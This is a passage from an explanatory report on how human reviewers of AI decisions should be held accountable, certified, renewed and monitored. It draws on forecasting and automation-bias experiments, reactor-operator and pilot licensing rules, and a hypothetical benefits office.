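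Half of the process score was based on habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half on trained forecasters' ratings of the written justifications. The table shows how accurate each group's averaged forecasts were and how often reading a justification led someone to change their own forecast. Accuracy is measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, added up over the possible answers. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

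| Forecasters answered for | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The people held accountable only for accuracy did best, and their lead over the process group grew during the season. Among individual forecasters, the differences were smaller, and the hybrid group did about as well as the accuracy group. In all three groups, people who reported using the recommended practices more often made better forecasts. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use those practices, was the least accurate.

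In a separate comparison, forecasters who were not held accountable to anyone scored 0.411, against 0.282 for a group held accountable for accuracy. Chang and colleagues caution that they did not randomly assign people to the first group, and its members had no training or feedback. The lack of training may not explain much of the gap, since untrained forecasters held accountable for accuracy did as well as trained ones.

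The process group shared knowledge more effectively. When readers changed their forecasts after reading a justification, about 85% of the changes made the forecasts more accurate, whichever group had written the justification. A thousand readings of the process group's justifications would therefore have improved about 90 forecasts, compared with about 70 for the group that answered for accuracy. So an officer's notes might help a colleague who reads them even if writing them doesn't help the officer.

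The forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy also received new scores about three times a month. The benefits officer would get comparable feedback only if her office planted errors.

Either kind of accountability can go wrong. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite managers at Heinz who manipulated the timing of shipments because they received bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next. Similarly, an officer judged only on her error rate could pass the difficult files to someone else. Process rules can lead staff to spend their effort on looking rigorous. The hybrid forecasters' results suggest that an office can require both kinds of accountability without losing much accuracy, provided that it has outcomes to measure.

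### Accountability and automation bias

In work for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka studied people who, unlike the forecasters, were checking a machine's recommendations. In one experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, students monitored gauges and a map during simulated flights, and half of them had an automated aid that told them when to act. The aid failed to mention six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although they knew that the instruments were always right and the aid was not.

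In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people made fewer errors of both types if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. They made more mistakes with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

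Paying people for accuracy can have some of the same effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments with AI advice that was usually wrong. People who earned a reward for accuracy asked for the advice less often and gave more correct answers, but they still admitted not knowing the answer far less often than people who had no AI. In these studies, as in Skitka's work on accountability, people had a stake in being right, so the results support measuring reviewers' accuracy at least as much as they support asking for reasons.

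Professionals may respond less to being held accountable. In another experiment, pilots flew a simulator with automated aids that sometimes failed, and making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whether or not the experimenters had told them they would be held accountable. The feeling may not have caused the difference, since careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable. Requiring officers to justify their decisions won't necessarily make them feel accountable for those decisions.

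### Written reasons for following an AI

Very few experiments have required people who use AI advice to give written reasons for their decisions. The most direct is *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). University students wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Four were sound. The researchers had designed the other four to be flawed: one cited an invented theory, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results and one proposed the wrong structure. One group of students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

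| | No reasons | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

If rejecting a flawed suggestion counts as catching an error, the catch rate rose from 35% to 59%. The false override rate went from 19% to 14%, a change small enough to be chance. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of what happened:

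Without reasons: d′ = z(0.35) − z(0.19) ≈ −0.39 + 0.88 = 0.49

With reasons: d′ = z(0.59) − z(0.14) ≈ 0.23 + 1.08 = 1.31

So the students who gave reasons were much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. If they had just become more suspicious, they would have rejected more of the good suggestions too.

A third group of students could accept all the suggestions with a single choice, and 32% did so. The share was almost the same among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately without giving a reason. The extra clicks evidently had no effect, which suggests that offices can't rely on an "Are you sure?" button for oversight.

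Tao and colleagues can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending more time. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, those who wrote reasons spent a median of about 297 seconds on the eight suggestions, compared with 121 for those who didn't. An office that requires notes without allowing time for them could lose much of the benefit. Half of the suggestions were flawed, a far higher share than a benefits officer would see, and the exercise was ungraded. The students also had to justify acceptances as well as rejections, so the result doesn't support rules that require reasons only when someone disagrees with the AI.

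Other ways of making people stop and think have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several measures in AI-assisted writing and found few significant differences in how often people overlooked the AI's errors. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from the AI helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while reflecting on their own confidence made little difference. The effect probably depends on what the reviewer has to think about. An officer asked "Which payment took this claimant over the limit?" has to go back to the bank statement, but can answer "How sure are you?"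 without looking at it.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Even if writing a note improves the officer's decision, the reasons in the note may not be the ones that led to it. The classic argument for this comes from a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They described asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when they explained their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

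Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what causes their judgements, so they offer a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would. The officer who reacts to the green bank logo may be doing the same when she gives her reasons.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people will even explain choices they didn't make. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give a person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these switches. When they missed a switch, they explained the choice, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. Similarly, when the pilots in the simulator described how they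 had made their decisions, they tended to remember cues that they expected to see but that had never appeared.

Critics of Nisbett and Wilson, notably Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, replied that people can accurately report their thoughts while they work, and become unreliable mainly when they have to reconstruct or explain them later. Many of a benefits officer's reasons are the kind she can report more reliably. If she adds £400 to £1,150 and compares the total with the limit, she can report each step. She is less likely to know why one family's circumstances struck her as exceptional. Ericsson and Simon's distinction also supports having her write each note when she decides, although even that note can leave out the logo.

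Stated reasons can nevertheless expose bad judgement. Many of the students who rejected the invented theory did so for reasons unrelated to its being invented. Twenty-four objected that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned that it might be false. One student asked why anyone would propose evidence against their own side. That student would have received full marks on a test that counted correct rejections, but Tao and colleagues point out that the same reasoning could lead someone to reject good advice elsewhere.

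An examiner can learn more from a bad reason than from a good one. If an officer writes that she refused a claim because the claimant "seemed evasive", either she acted on a bad ground or she thinks it is a good one, and the office needs to know either way. If she writes that the income was above the limit, she may have checked it or may just have known what to write. Vague notes are even harder to interpret. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion they received, so an examiner can't tell from their notes whether they thought about any of them.

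Trying to explain something can also show people how little they understand it. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after writing step-by-step explanations of how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. An officer who believes she knows how the AI calculates income might discover, while explaining it, that she doesn't know how it treats a refund. It is useful to find this gap in her knowledge of the system at certification, but it doesn't reveal why she decided any particular case.

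### People who know the rule but can't use it

The opposite failure, being able to state an idea but not use it, is easier to miss because it sounds like competence. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) describes university students who can recite the formal definition of a limit in calculus but can't use it to write a proof or decide whether a particular function has a limit. Testing concepts instead of calculation doesn't solve this, because students can memorise concepts too.

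Officer 3 might be such a person. Asked about family loans, he says correctly that they don't count as income because the claimant has to pay them back. But the loan appears on the bank statement only as "£400 from Anna, good luck with the move", and two later payments of £50 go to an A. Kowalska. He doesn't connect them, so he validates the refusal. An examiner who only asked him for the rule would pass him, and a course on the rules would teach him what he already knows. To see whether he uses the rule, the office has to give him files to decide, including pairs that differ in a single fact.

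### When only disagreement needs a reason

Many organisations ask for a reason only when the reviewer overrides the system. This saves time, helps developers find the system's mistakes and may discourage careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the system easier than overriding it.

Let p be the probability, in the officer's view, that a recommended refusal is wrong. As before, M is the harm from missing an error and W is the harm from a wrong override. Let c be the burden of writing a note, on the same scale. If only overrides need a note, she will override when

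pM > (1 − p)W + c, or p > (W + c) / (M + W)

Suppose she considers a missed error three times as bad as a wrong override. If writing a note doesn't bother her at all, she overrides whenever she thinks the refusal is more than 25% likely to be wrong. If she is so busy that writing a note bothers her as much as one wrong override, she overrides only when she thinks the refusal is more than 50% likely to be wrong.

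A reviewer with Reviewer B's ability to tell cases apart, a d′ of 2.12, would catch about 29 of the 50 wrong refusals in 1,000 at the lower threshold and about 19 at the higher one. At the higher threshold, she would also overturn fewer sound refusals, about 7 instead of 25. If every decision needed an equally long note, c would appear on both sides of the inequality and cancel out, so her threshold would return to 25%. She might also judge the cases better, as the students did.

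The UK Home Office has a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) that recommends which immigration action staff should consider next. According to the Guardian's report on training materials obtained by the campaign group Privacy International in 2024, staff have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that a member of staff considers each recommendation and that there are "no targets" for how many they accept or reject. Having no targets removes one kind of pressure to agree, but accepting is still less work. There seems to be no published comparison with a version that asks for reasons either way, so it is unclear how much the extra work of rejecting affects the staff's decisions.

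Kentucky introduced a similar rule for judges in 2011. Judges had to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and release without a cash payment became the default for people with low or moderate scores. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a presentation on the reform, notes that judges could depart from the default but had to give a reason. A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020), found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

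The reform introduced the scores, the default and the duty to give reasons together, so we can't credit the initial rise to any one of them. But the decline shows that having to give a reason doesn't keep people in agreement for long with recommendations they dislike. A judge who has already explained a hundred departures probably finds the next one easy to explain, especially if a standard phrase will do.

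Judges in Virginia could often ignore a recommendation without giving a reason. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* finds that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia meant to incarcerate fewer low-risk offenders had little or no effect on incarceration rates. The states differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the duty to give reasons, but it doesn't suggest that Kentucky's requirement made a large difference.

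US federal judges have to explain every sentence they impose, but in *Rita v. United States* (2007) the Supreme Court said that a judge who simply applies the federal sentencing guidelines doesn't necessarily have to explain at length. In *Gall v. United States*, later that year, it said that a major departure from the guidelines needs a more significant justification than a minor one. Departures nevertheless became more common after the Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Having to write more may have discouraged some judges from departing, but it evidently didn't stop most of those who wanted to.

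The effect of these rules probably depends on what the reviewer wants. A judge with a firm view about a defendant will put up with some paperwork, but a tired officer with 120 files may not do so over a slight doubt about one of them. Many wrong refusals would be discovered through such doubts.

### Reasons drafted by an AI

An office could make the paperwork equal for both decisions by having a language model write all of it. The officer would click "validate" or "override", and the software would produce a paragraph with the date, the amount and the relevant rule. But that paragraph, like the AI-written letters to claimants discussed earlier, would not be evidence that she had understood the case.

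Osano describes the same problem in mathematics examinations. Correct working used to be evidence of a student's competence because the student had to produce it. Once an AI can contribute, the working comes from both the student's competence and the AI's help, and an examiner needs further evidence to tell how much came from each.

A drafted reason might also influence the decision if the officer sees it before deciding. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutral explanation written by a language model, but their decisions were no more accurate. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people played hiring managers in an experiment. Showing them the AI's reasoning made them trust the AI more and make less use of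 information that only they had, which for the benefits officer could be an unscanned letter from the claimant's sister.

Banning drafting software would only partly help. Some of the students who accepted flawed suggestions typed their reasons themselves but repeated the AI's stated benefits, such as better flow, without checking whether the change suited their proposal. An officer writing her own note can copy the system's reasoning in the same way.

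The officer could instead write one sentence of her own before seeing the draft, naming the fact that decided the case. The office could also plant errors in the drafts. If the bank statement shows that the £400 arrived on 3 March and the draft says 3 May, an officer who has checked the draft against the file will correct the date.

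## What a reviewer's certificate covers and when it should lapse

Suppose the benefits officer passes a test with seeded errors and gives good reasons when an examiner questions her. Her office still has to decide which files those results qualify her to review, and for how long. A certificate records that decision. By issuing it, the office predicts that an officer who did well on certain files, with a certain version of the system, will do well on similar files some months later. That prediction becomes less reliable as the files, the system and the officer change.

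### The standards so far

None of the laws discussed earlier requires reviewers to hold a certificate. It is unclear whether any accredited scheme exists for people who review AI decisions, and researchers have not agreed on what one should test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" as one of the field's fundamental open questions.

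The European standard meant to add detail to Article 14 of the AI Act isn't finished either. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German engineering association, described a single document, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The drafters have since split it. Part 1, which went out for comment in May as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight is now in Part 3, prEN 18229-3, available in draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute, which took comments until 7 October.

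The contents list of Part 3 includes clauses on testing for automation bias and on training material. The only clause listed on reviewers' competency is for people who check matches from remote biometric identification, so it would not cover the benefits officer. VDE also expected the standard to cover competency requirements that providers put in their instructions for use. The supplier of the benefits software would then specify who is fit to check it, and a supplier has little reason to make its product sound difficult to supervise.

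ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), reached the draft stage in November 2025, and the German comment period ended in February 2026. ISO/IEC intends it for organisations of every type, but it is guidance, so an office could not pass or fail it. Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), has issued practical recommendations on human oversight for use until the European standards arrive. More specific documents cover related jobs. A biometric standard from ISO/IEC (2025) includes competence requirements for operators, and a European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), is due for publication in July 2027.

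A certification body could nevertheless set up a scheme for reviewers now. ISO/IEC's *General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons* (2026), known as ISO/IEC 17024, sets the rules for such bodies in any occupation. It defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results" and distinguishes it from qualification, which means demonstrated education, training or work experience. It also requires a scheme that sets the competence criteria for an occupation and the method of testing them. An office that is offered a commercial certificate in AI oversight should ask to see the scheme behind it. If the criteria don't include catching wrong decisions, the certificate is closer to a qualification.

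According to the same standard, alternatives to certification may still be necessary for posts in public services. A benefits office might reasonably prefer to authorise its own officers, and most of what follows applies equally to internal authorisations and outside certificates.

### What the certificate should state

ISO/IEC defines the scope of a certification as the specific jobs, roles or functions a person can perform competently. A scope of "reviewer of housing claims" would fit this definition but cover far more than any test had examined. The table shows what a more useful certificate for the benefits officer might contain.

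| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Reviews recommended refusals of housing support and may override them |
| Case types | Salaried employees, including family loans and gifts; not the self-employed |
| System | Version 4.2 |
| Catch rate in test | 29 of 29 seeded errors |
| False override rate in test | 27 of 551 sound recommendations (5%) |
| Reasons | Examiner questioned her on 29 decided files, including validated refusals |
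| Conditions | 40 files a day, bank statements on screen |
| Dates | Tested in March 2026; lapses in March 2027, or earlier if the system, the cases or the conditions change |

People who judge reviewers by their outcomes would insist on the two rates, reported separately for each case type. They would also want the office to plant the errors in ordinary work, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Those who think a reviewer must be able to explain herself would care most about the entry on reasons. They would add pairs of files that differ in only one fact, to test whether the reasons she gives are the ones she decides on. On the third view, the test is worthless unless she takes it at her normal pace and on her normal screen, and the certificate should lapse if the office triples her caseload.

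One set of files could meet all these demands. But an office that lacks the resources for the questioning should keep the certificate's line for reasons and mark it "not examined". Otherwise a manager may assume that an officer with 29 catches also understands the system, when the officer might be relying on a bank's green logo.

A certificate should specify the reviewer's role with the same care. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of oversight: a person takes over when the AI fails, detects its errors, or relies on it so well that the two together outperform either alone. An officer who can process claims by hand during a system failure is fit for the first, but that doesn't show that she would notice a wrong recommendation when the system appears to be working.

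### Reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who operate reactors and has long experience of deciding when a licence should lapse. The conditions in the table come from *Subpart F—Licenses* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, as they stood in August 2026. The right-hand column applies each condition to the benefits office.

| | Operator of a power reactor | Possible equivalent for the benefits officer |
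|---|---|---|
| Where the licence is valid | One facility, and only the controls named in it | One AI system, and only the case types tested |
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | A minimum number of days spent reviewing per quarter |
| Return after too little practice | 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction | A week in which a colleague checks every decision |
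| Requalification | A programme of at most 24 months, followed promptly by the next, with a written examination and an annual operating test | A yearly test with seeded errors, and questions about the rules and the system every two years |
| Expiry | After six years, or when the job ends | After a fixed period, or when she changes jobs |

An operator who falls below the minimum keeps the licence but can't use it. Before the operator returns, the plant has to certify that their qualifications are current and that the 40 hours included a complete tour of the plant and the required shift handovers. Operators of reactors that don't produce power, such as research reactors, need only four hours a quarter, and six supervised hours to return.

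The NRC requires operators to show in an annual operating test that they understand the necessary actions and can perform them. If an evaluation shows a clear need, the operator enters an accelerated retraining programme. The plant must keep each operator's examination answers until the licence is renewed, so an inspector can see what the operator got wrong as well as whether they passed.

A requirement for an "annual" test can allow nearly two years between tests. In an inspection procedure, the NRC (2024) interprets the word as at least once every calendar year, so an operator who takes one test in January and the next in December of the following year complies. A benefits office that wants a test every twelve months should therefore put an expiry date on the certificate.

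These rules may soon change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed a broad revision in September that would, among other things, add flexibility in licensing control-room staff. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final version. But the 24-month limit seems well established, since the NRC kept it in Part 53 (eCFR), a newer set of reactor rules that it finalized in March 2026.

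### Pilots

Aviation rules require pilots to have recent practice as well as a licence. Under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, a US pilot may carry passengers only after making at least three take-offs and three landings in the preceding 90 days, in an aircraft of the same category and class, and of the same type if that type needs its own rating. Airline pilots must make theirs in the type they are going to fly. Airline pilots who fall short must make three take-offs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including one take-off with a simulated engine failure. As with reactor operators, requalifying involves supervised work and not just an examination.

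The FAA can also require "differences training" before a pilot moves between variants of one aircraft type. This ranges from reading a bulletin to flying a simulator, depending on how much the variants differ. It spares pilots a complete course for every new model, which makes it attractive for reviewers of AI systems that change often.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a qualification carry over to a changed system. The FAA allowed pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX after a computer-based course, without a simulator session. Neither the course nor the pilots' manual described MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after MCAS activated on faulty sensor data, killing 346 people. In 2020 the FAA made simulator training compulsory before the MAX returned to service. Both the software's design and the training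 were at fault. Boeing had a commercial interest in keeping the training short, because airlines prefer an aircraft their pilots can fly without much retraining. An AI supplier has a similar interest in calling an update minor, so the supplier shouldn't decide whether reviewers need a new test.

### Where the comparison fails

A reactor's controls may stay largely the same for years, and the rules require operators to know about any design changes. AI systems go from development to use on shorter cycles, as Gaube and colleagues point out, and their accuracy can decline even without an update, which engineers call model drift. An office that rents its system as an online service may not know that the supplier has replaced the model. Checking the version number won't reveal that a system trained on last year's claimants has become less accurate for this year's.

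The NRC can also list most of what its operators need to practise. Its default programme names 27 manoeuvres and malfunctions, including a loss of coolant and a stuck control rod, though plants may use an approved alternative based on their own analysis of the job. Operators rehearse many of these in a simulator, and the physics of a coolant leak doesn't change. Nobody can list an AI system's future mistakes in the same way. The office can seed the errors it knows about, but the system's next version may make new ones.

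A reactor operator who mishandles a simulated leak sees the consequences within minutes, but the benefits officer may never learn that she validated a wrong refusal. A plant also cannot lawfully run its reactor without licensed operators, while a benefits office can keep refusing claims after all its reviewers' certificates have lapsed.

The nuclear and aviation rules are therefore better evidence about how to organise renewal than about how often to renew. They are no reason to think that 24 months or 90 days would suit a reviewer of AI decisions.

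### Gaps in coverage

Even if every officer has a certificate, some decisions may not be covered. These coverage gaps can involve scope, time or staffing. In a scope gap, the officer's certificate is current but doesn't cover the case type or the system version. For example, an officer certified only for salaried employees might receive a self-employed claimant's file. In a time gap, an officer whose certificate expired in June is still reviewing in July. In a staffing gap, the certified officers are ill or on holiday, and a colleague without a certificate reviews their cases.

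Suppose that 95% of an office's decisions fall within certified case types, 90% have a reviewer whose certificate is current, and 80% involve the certified system version. The remaining 10% in the middle figure combine time and staffing gaps, since those reviewers either let their certificates lapse or never had one. If the three conditions are independent of one another, the share of decisions that meets them all is

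0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684, or about 68%

Almost a third of the office's decisions have at least one gap, but a manager who saw the three figures separately might think nearly everything was covered.

The conditions are unlikely to be exactly independent. If no decision had more than one gap, the uncovered shares of 5%, 10% and 20% would add up to 35%, leaving 65% covered. If the gaps overlapped as much as possible, every uncovered decision would be among the 20% with the wrong system version, and coverage would be 80%. From these three figures alone, the true share could be anywhere between 65% and 80%. The office can find the exact share by recording the reviewer, date, case type and system version for each decision and comparing them with its certificates. The logs required by the AI Act would contain some of this information, but they don't have to include who reviewed the case or what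 her certificate covered.

The share of decisions covered may also overstate how well claimants are protected, because the system is most likely to err in new versions and on unfamiliar cases. If it errs in 4% of the covered decisions and 10% of the others, every 10,000 recommendations would include about 274 errors in the covered part and 316 outside it. Certified reviewers would handle 68% of the files but see only 46% of the errors.

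The office won't always be able to send a file outside a reviewer's certificate to a certified officer, and delaying the file could leave a family without rent. The office could instead let uncertified staff approve payments but not validate refusals. Some ineligible claimants would then get money, but certified officers would still check refusals, where errors are harder to find.

### When to renew

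The simplest rule is to renew every certificate on a fixed date. Managers can plan for it, and it catches slow changes that nobody notices, such as a gradual loss of skill. But a fixed date doesn't take account of changes to the system. The officer in the earlier example, whose catch rate fell from 90% to about 9% when the supplier corrected a misreading, could have kept a valid annual certificate for months afterwards. The alternative is to require renewal after certain events, such as a change to the system.

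| Renewal after | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period | Slow loss of skill | Changes between dates |
| A system update | New kinds of error | Drift without an update |
| A change in the cases | New groups of claimants, new sources of income | Changes the office doesn't measure |
| A long absence | Loss of practice and of current knowledge | Reviewers who are present but approve everything |

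Renewal after every update sounds safest but can leave officers uncertified most of the time. A test with 29 seeded errors among 580 files takes the officer 14.5 working days at 40 files a day. If L is the length of the test and T the time between updates, her certificate matches the system in use for a share of the time equal to

1 − L/T, or zero if L is longer than T

With an update every month (about 21 working days), that is 31%. With one every three months it is 77%, and with one a year about 94%. The 80% in the earlier example corresponds to an update roughly every three and a half months.

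An office could avoid this gap by testing officers on each update before installing it, as airlines train pilots before they fly a new variant of an aircraft. But if the update fixes an error that is costing claimants money, waiting three weeks for the test would harm them. A shorter test with errors in half the files would need only 58 files, though officers would probably catch a larger share of errors in it than they do at work.

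Something like differences training offers a compromise. Suppose the office runs 5,000 closed files through both versions, and the recommendations differ in 150. It can check those 150 by hand, find where the new version is wrong, and plant errors of that kind in the officers' work. Officers keep their certificates if the versions hardly differ, but take a short test if the new version makes a new kind of mistake, covering only that mistake. Comparing closed files can't reveal errors on claims unlike any in those files, so the office still needs a full test from time to time.

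A change in the cases is harder to spot because no supplier announces it. An officer who sees two savings-club payments in a month may not realize that the share of files with such payments has risen from 1% to 6% across the office, so someone has to track the totals. Gaube and colleagues separate this kind of oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks, from the review of single outputs, and suggest that different people may do each. The office could decide in advance, for example, that any source of income found in more than 5% of files must appear in the officers' tests.

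A reviewer's absence is the easiest event to detect, but attendance alone is little evidence of competence. A reactor operator meets the quarterly minimum with 56 or 60 hours on shift. An officer could work the same hours, approve every recommendation and learn nothing, so her minimum should include some decisions with known answers.

None of these rules is enough alone, so a reasonable arrangement would combine a fixed expiry date as a backstop, a short test after any update that meaningfully changes recommendations, and a supervised return after a long absence.

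### Practice without the AI

The NRC's default programme also requires operators to practise controlling the plant by hand. Each year they practise manual control of steam generators or feedwater during startup and shutdown, and every two years they practise handling the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can use a simulator if the plant isn't available. The regulators evidently don't assume that operators keep their manual skills by monitoring automation.

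The fall in adenoma detection among the Polish doctors when they worked without AI is a reason to ask the same of reviewers. The benefits office could hide the system's recommendation on one file in 20, or two a day. The officer would decide each of these claims from the bank statements and the rules, then see the recommendation. If she and the system disagreed, a colleague would settle the claim before the claimant got a letter. If an unaided decision took ten minutes longer than a review, this would add 20 minutes of work a day. In a quarter of about 60 working days, she would decide about 120 claims on her own.

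The order matters because once she has seen "refuse" on a file, that file is a poor test of whether she could have decided it alone.

Requiring unaided practice to renew a certificate makes sense, but reviewers still need to be tested with the AI switched on. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment kept their ability to classify recordings but still gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. An officer could decide 120 claims well by herself and then defer to the system on the other 2,280. One file in 20 is also a guess at the right amount of practice. It is easy to organise, but it may be too little to preserve a difficult skill and more than an easy one needs.

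### Objections to certificates

Testing takes time. A test with 29 seeded errors adds 29 files to the officer's work, or nearly five hours at ten minutes each. Questioning her on 29 decided files for 20 minutes each takes almost ten more hours of her time, and the same amount of the examiner's. Done once a year, this takes up less than 1% of the officer's 1,600 working hours, though someone also has to prepare the seeds. Repeating it after every monthly update would take 174 hours, or about 11%, which few offices could spare. This is a strong reason to keep tests after updates short, but a weak reason not to test at all. The amount of testing can also vary with the stakes, as it does for reactor operators, whose minimum practice ranges from four to 60 hours a quarter. An officer who oversees a tool that sorts incoming post needs less testing than one who oversees a tool that refuses people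 housing support.

A more serious worry is that certificates create false comfort. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that the ability to oversee an AI cannot be seen in its output and "decays precisely when the system is good". Outsiders can see that an organisation appointed and trained a reviewer, but Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, considers these steps a poor proxy for the ability. He thinks a firm that sells human back-up for an AI can prove the back-up is real only by promising to pay when it fails.

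The fewer failures come to light, the larger the promised payment must be. If v is the client's loss and θ is the probability that someone can establish a failure, the payment must be at least v/θ to make up for the loss on average. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a claimant £2,000 and only one in five comes to light. The payment would have to be £10,000, and Bauer acknowledges that it is uncertain how far courts will let such a payment exceed the actual loss. The promise is therefore least practical for hidden errors like wrong refusals, which the office most needs its reviewers to catch.

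A certificate based on seeded errors avoids part of Bauer's criticism, because planting errors makes the ability visible. But an officer can pass in March and lose her concentration by May, and a manager who has a certificate on file may stop checking. The office can reduce that risk by continuing to plant a few errors between tests. ISO/IEC's *General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons* (2025), an earlier draft of the 2026 standard, would call this surveillance, meaning periodic monitoring of a certified person's performance while the certificate is valid. The office should also publish the share of decisions its certificates cover, because that share could be only 68% even if all its reviewers are certified.

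Certification can also exclude good reviewers, and a strict pass mark will often do so. The table is for an officer who catches 95% of errors in the long run.

| Pass mark | Catch rate it supports at 95% confidence | Chance that this officer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 of 29 | Above 90% | 23% |
| 45 of 46 | Above 90% | 32% |
| 26 of 29 | Above about 75% | 95% |

An office that requires 29 out of 29 would turn away this excellent officer more than three times in four. Lowering the mark to 26 would let her through but would support a much weaker claim about everyone who passed. Allowing unlimited resits would also weaken the claim, because a reviewer with a true catch rate of exactly 90% has about a 5% chance of getting 29 out of 29 on one attempt but about a 21% chance of doing so at least once in five.

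More evidence solves this. With about 200 seeded errors and a limit of 12 misses, the office could still support the claim that the officer's catch rate is above 90%, and she would pass about 80% of the time. If one file in 20 contains a seeded error, the test takes 4,000 files, or 100 working days. The office could give her a provisional certificate if she catches at least 26 of the first 29 errors. It could then have a colleague check a sample of her refusals and combine all her results until it has enough.

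Rules about recent practice also exclude people, mainly part-time staff and those returning from parental leave or a long illness, who may be as good as ever. Both precedents offer a short supervised return, and an office could do the same. It can also narrow a certificate instead of withdrawing it, as the ISO/IEC standard allows. An officer who misses errors in self-employed claimants' files but catches nearly all errors elsewhere could keep reviewing salaried employees' files while she learns to read business accounts.

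## What to do about reviewers who cannot explain their judgements

An officer who passes her yearly test still makes thousands of decisions that nobody examines. Her office can monitor them using records it mostly keeps already, such as how often she overrides the system, how long she takes and what she writes. A manager can use these records to decide which officers to look at more closely, but not to determine whether an officer is competent.

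### Signals from everyday work

| Signal | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, compared with the system's measured error rate | She overrides almost nothing, although the system makes mistakes | Whether she overrides the right files |
| Time per file | She closed a file too quickly to have read it | Whether she spent a long time reading or on the phone |
| Repeated stock phrases | Her notes give a checker nothing to work with | Whether the decisions behind them were sound |
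| Disagreement with a colleague on the same file | At least one of them is wrong, if the file has a right answer | Which one, or whether two who agree are both wrong |
| A sample of her reasons, read beside the files | She cites facts that are irrelevant or not in the file | Whether the facts she cites led to her decision |

The override rate gives the quickest warning. If the system is wrong about 5% of files, an officer who catches 80% of its errors overrides at least 4% of the files she reviews. Her chance of getting through 100 files (two and a half days' work) without an override is less than 2% (0.96¹⁰⁰). Ghanem would compare time per file with the time a competent reviewer needs, but an office has to measure that time first. Speed alone doesn't prove carelessness, since the specialists in the knee-scan experiment were both fast and hard to mislead.

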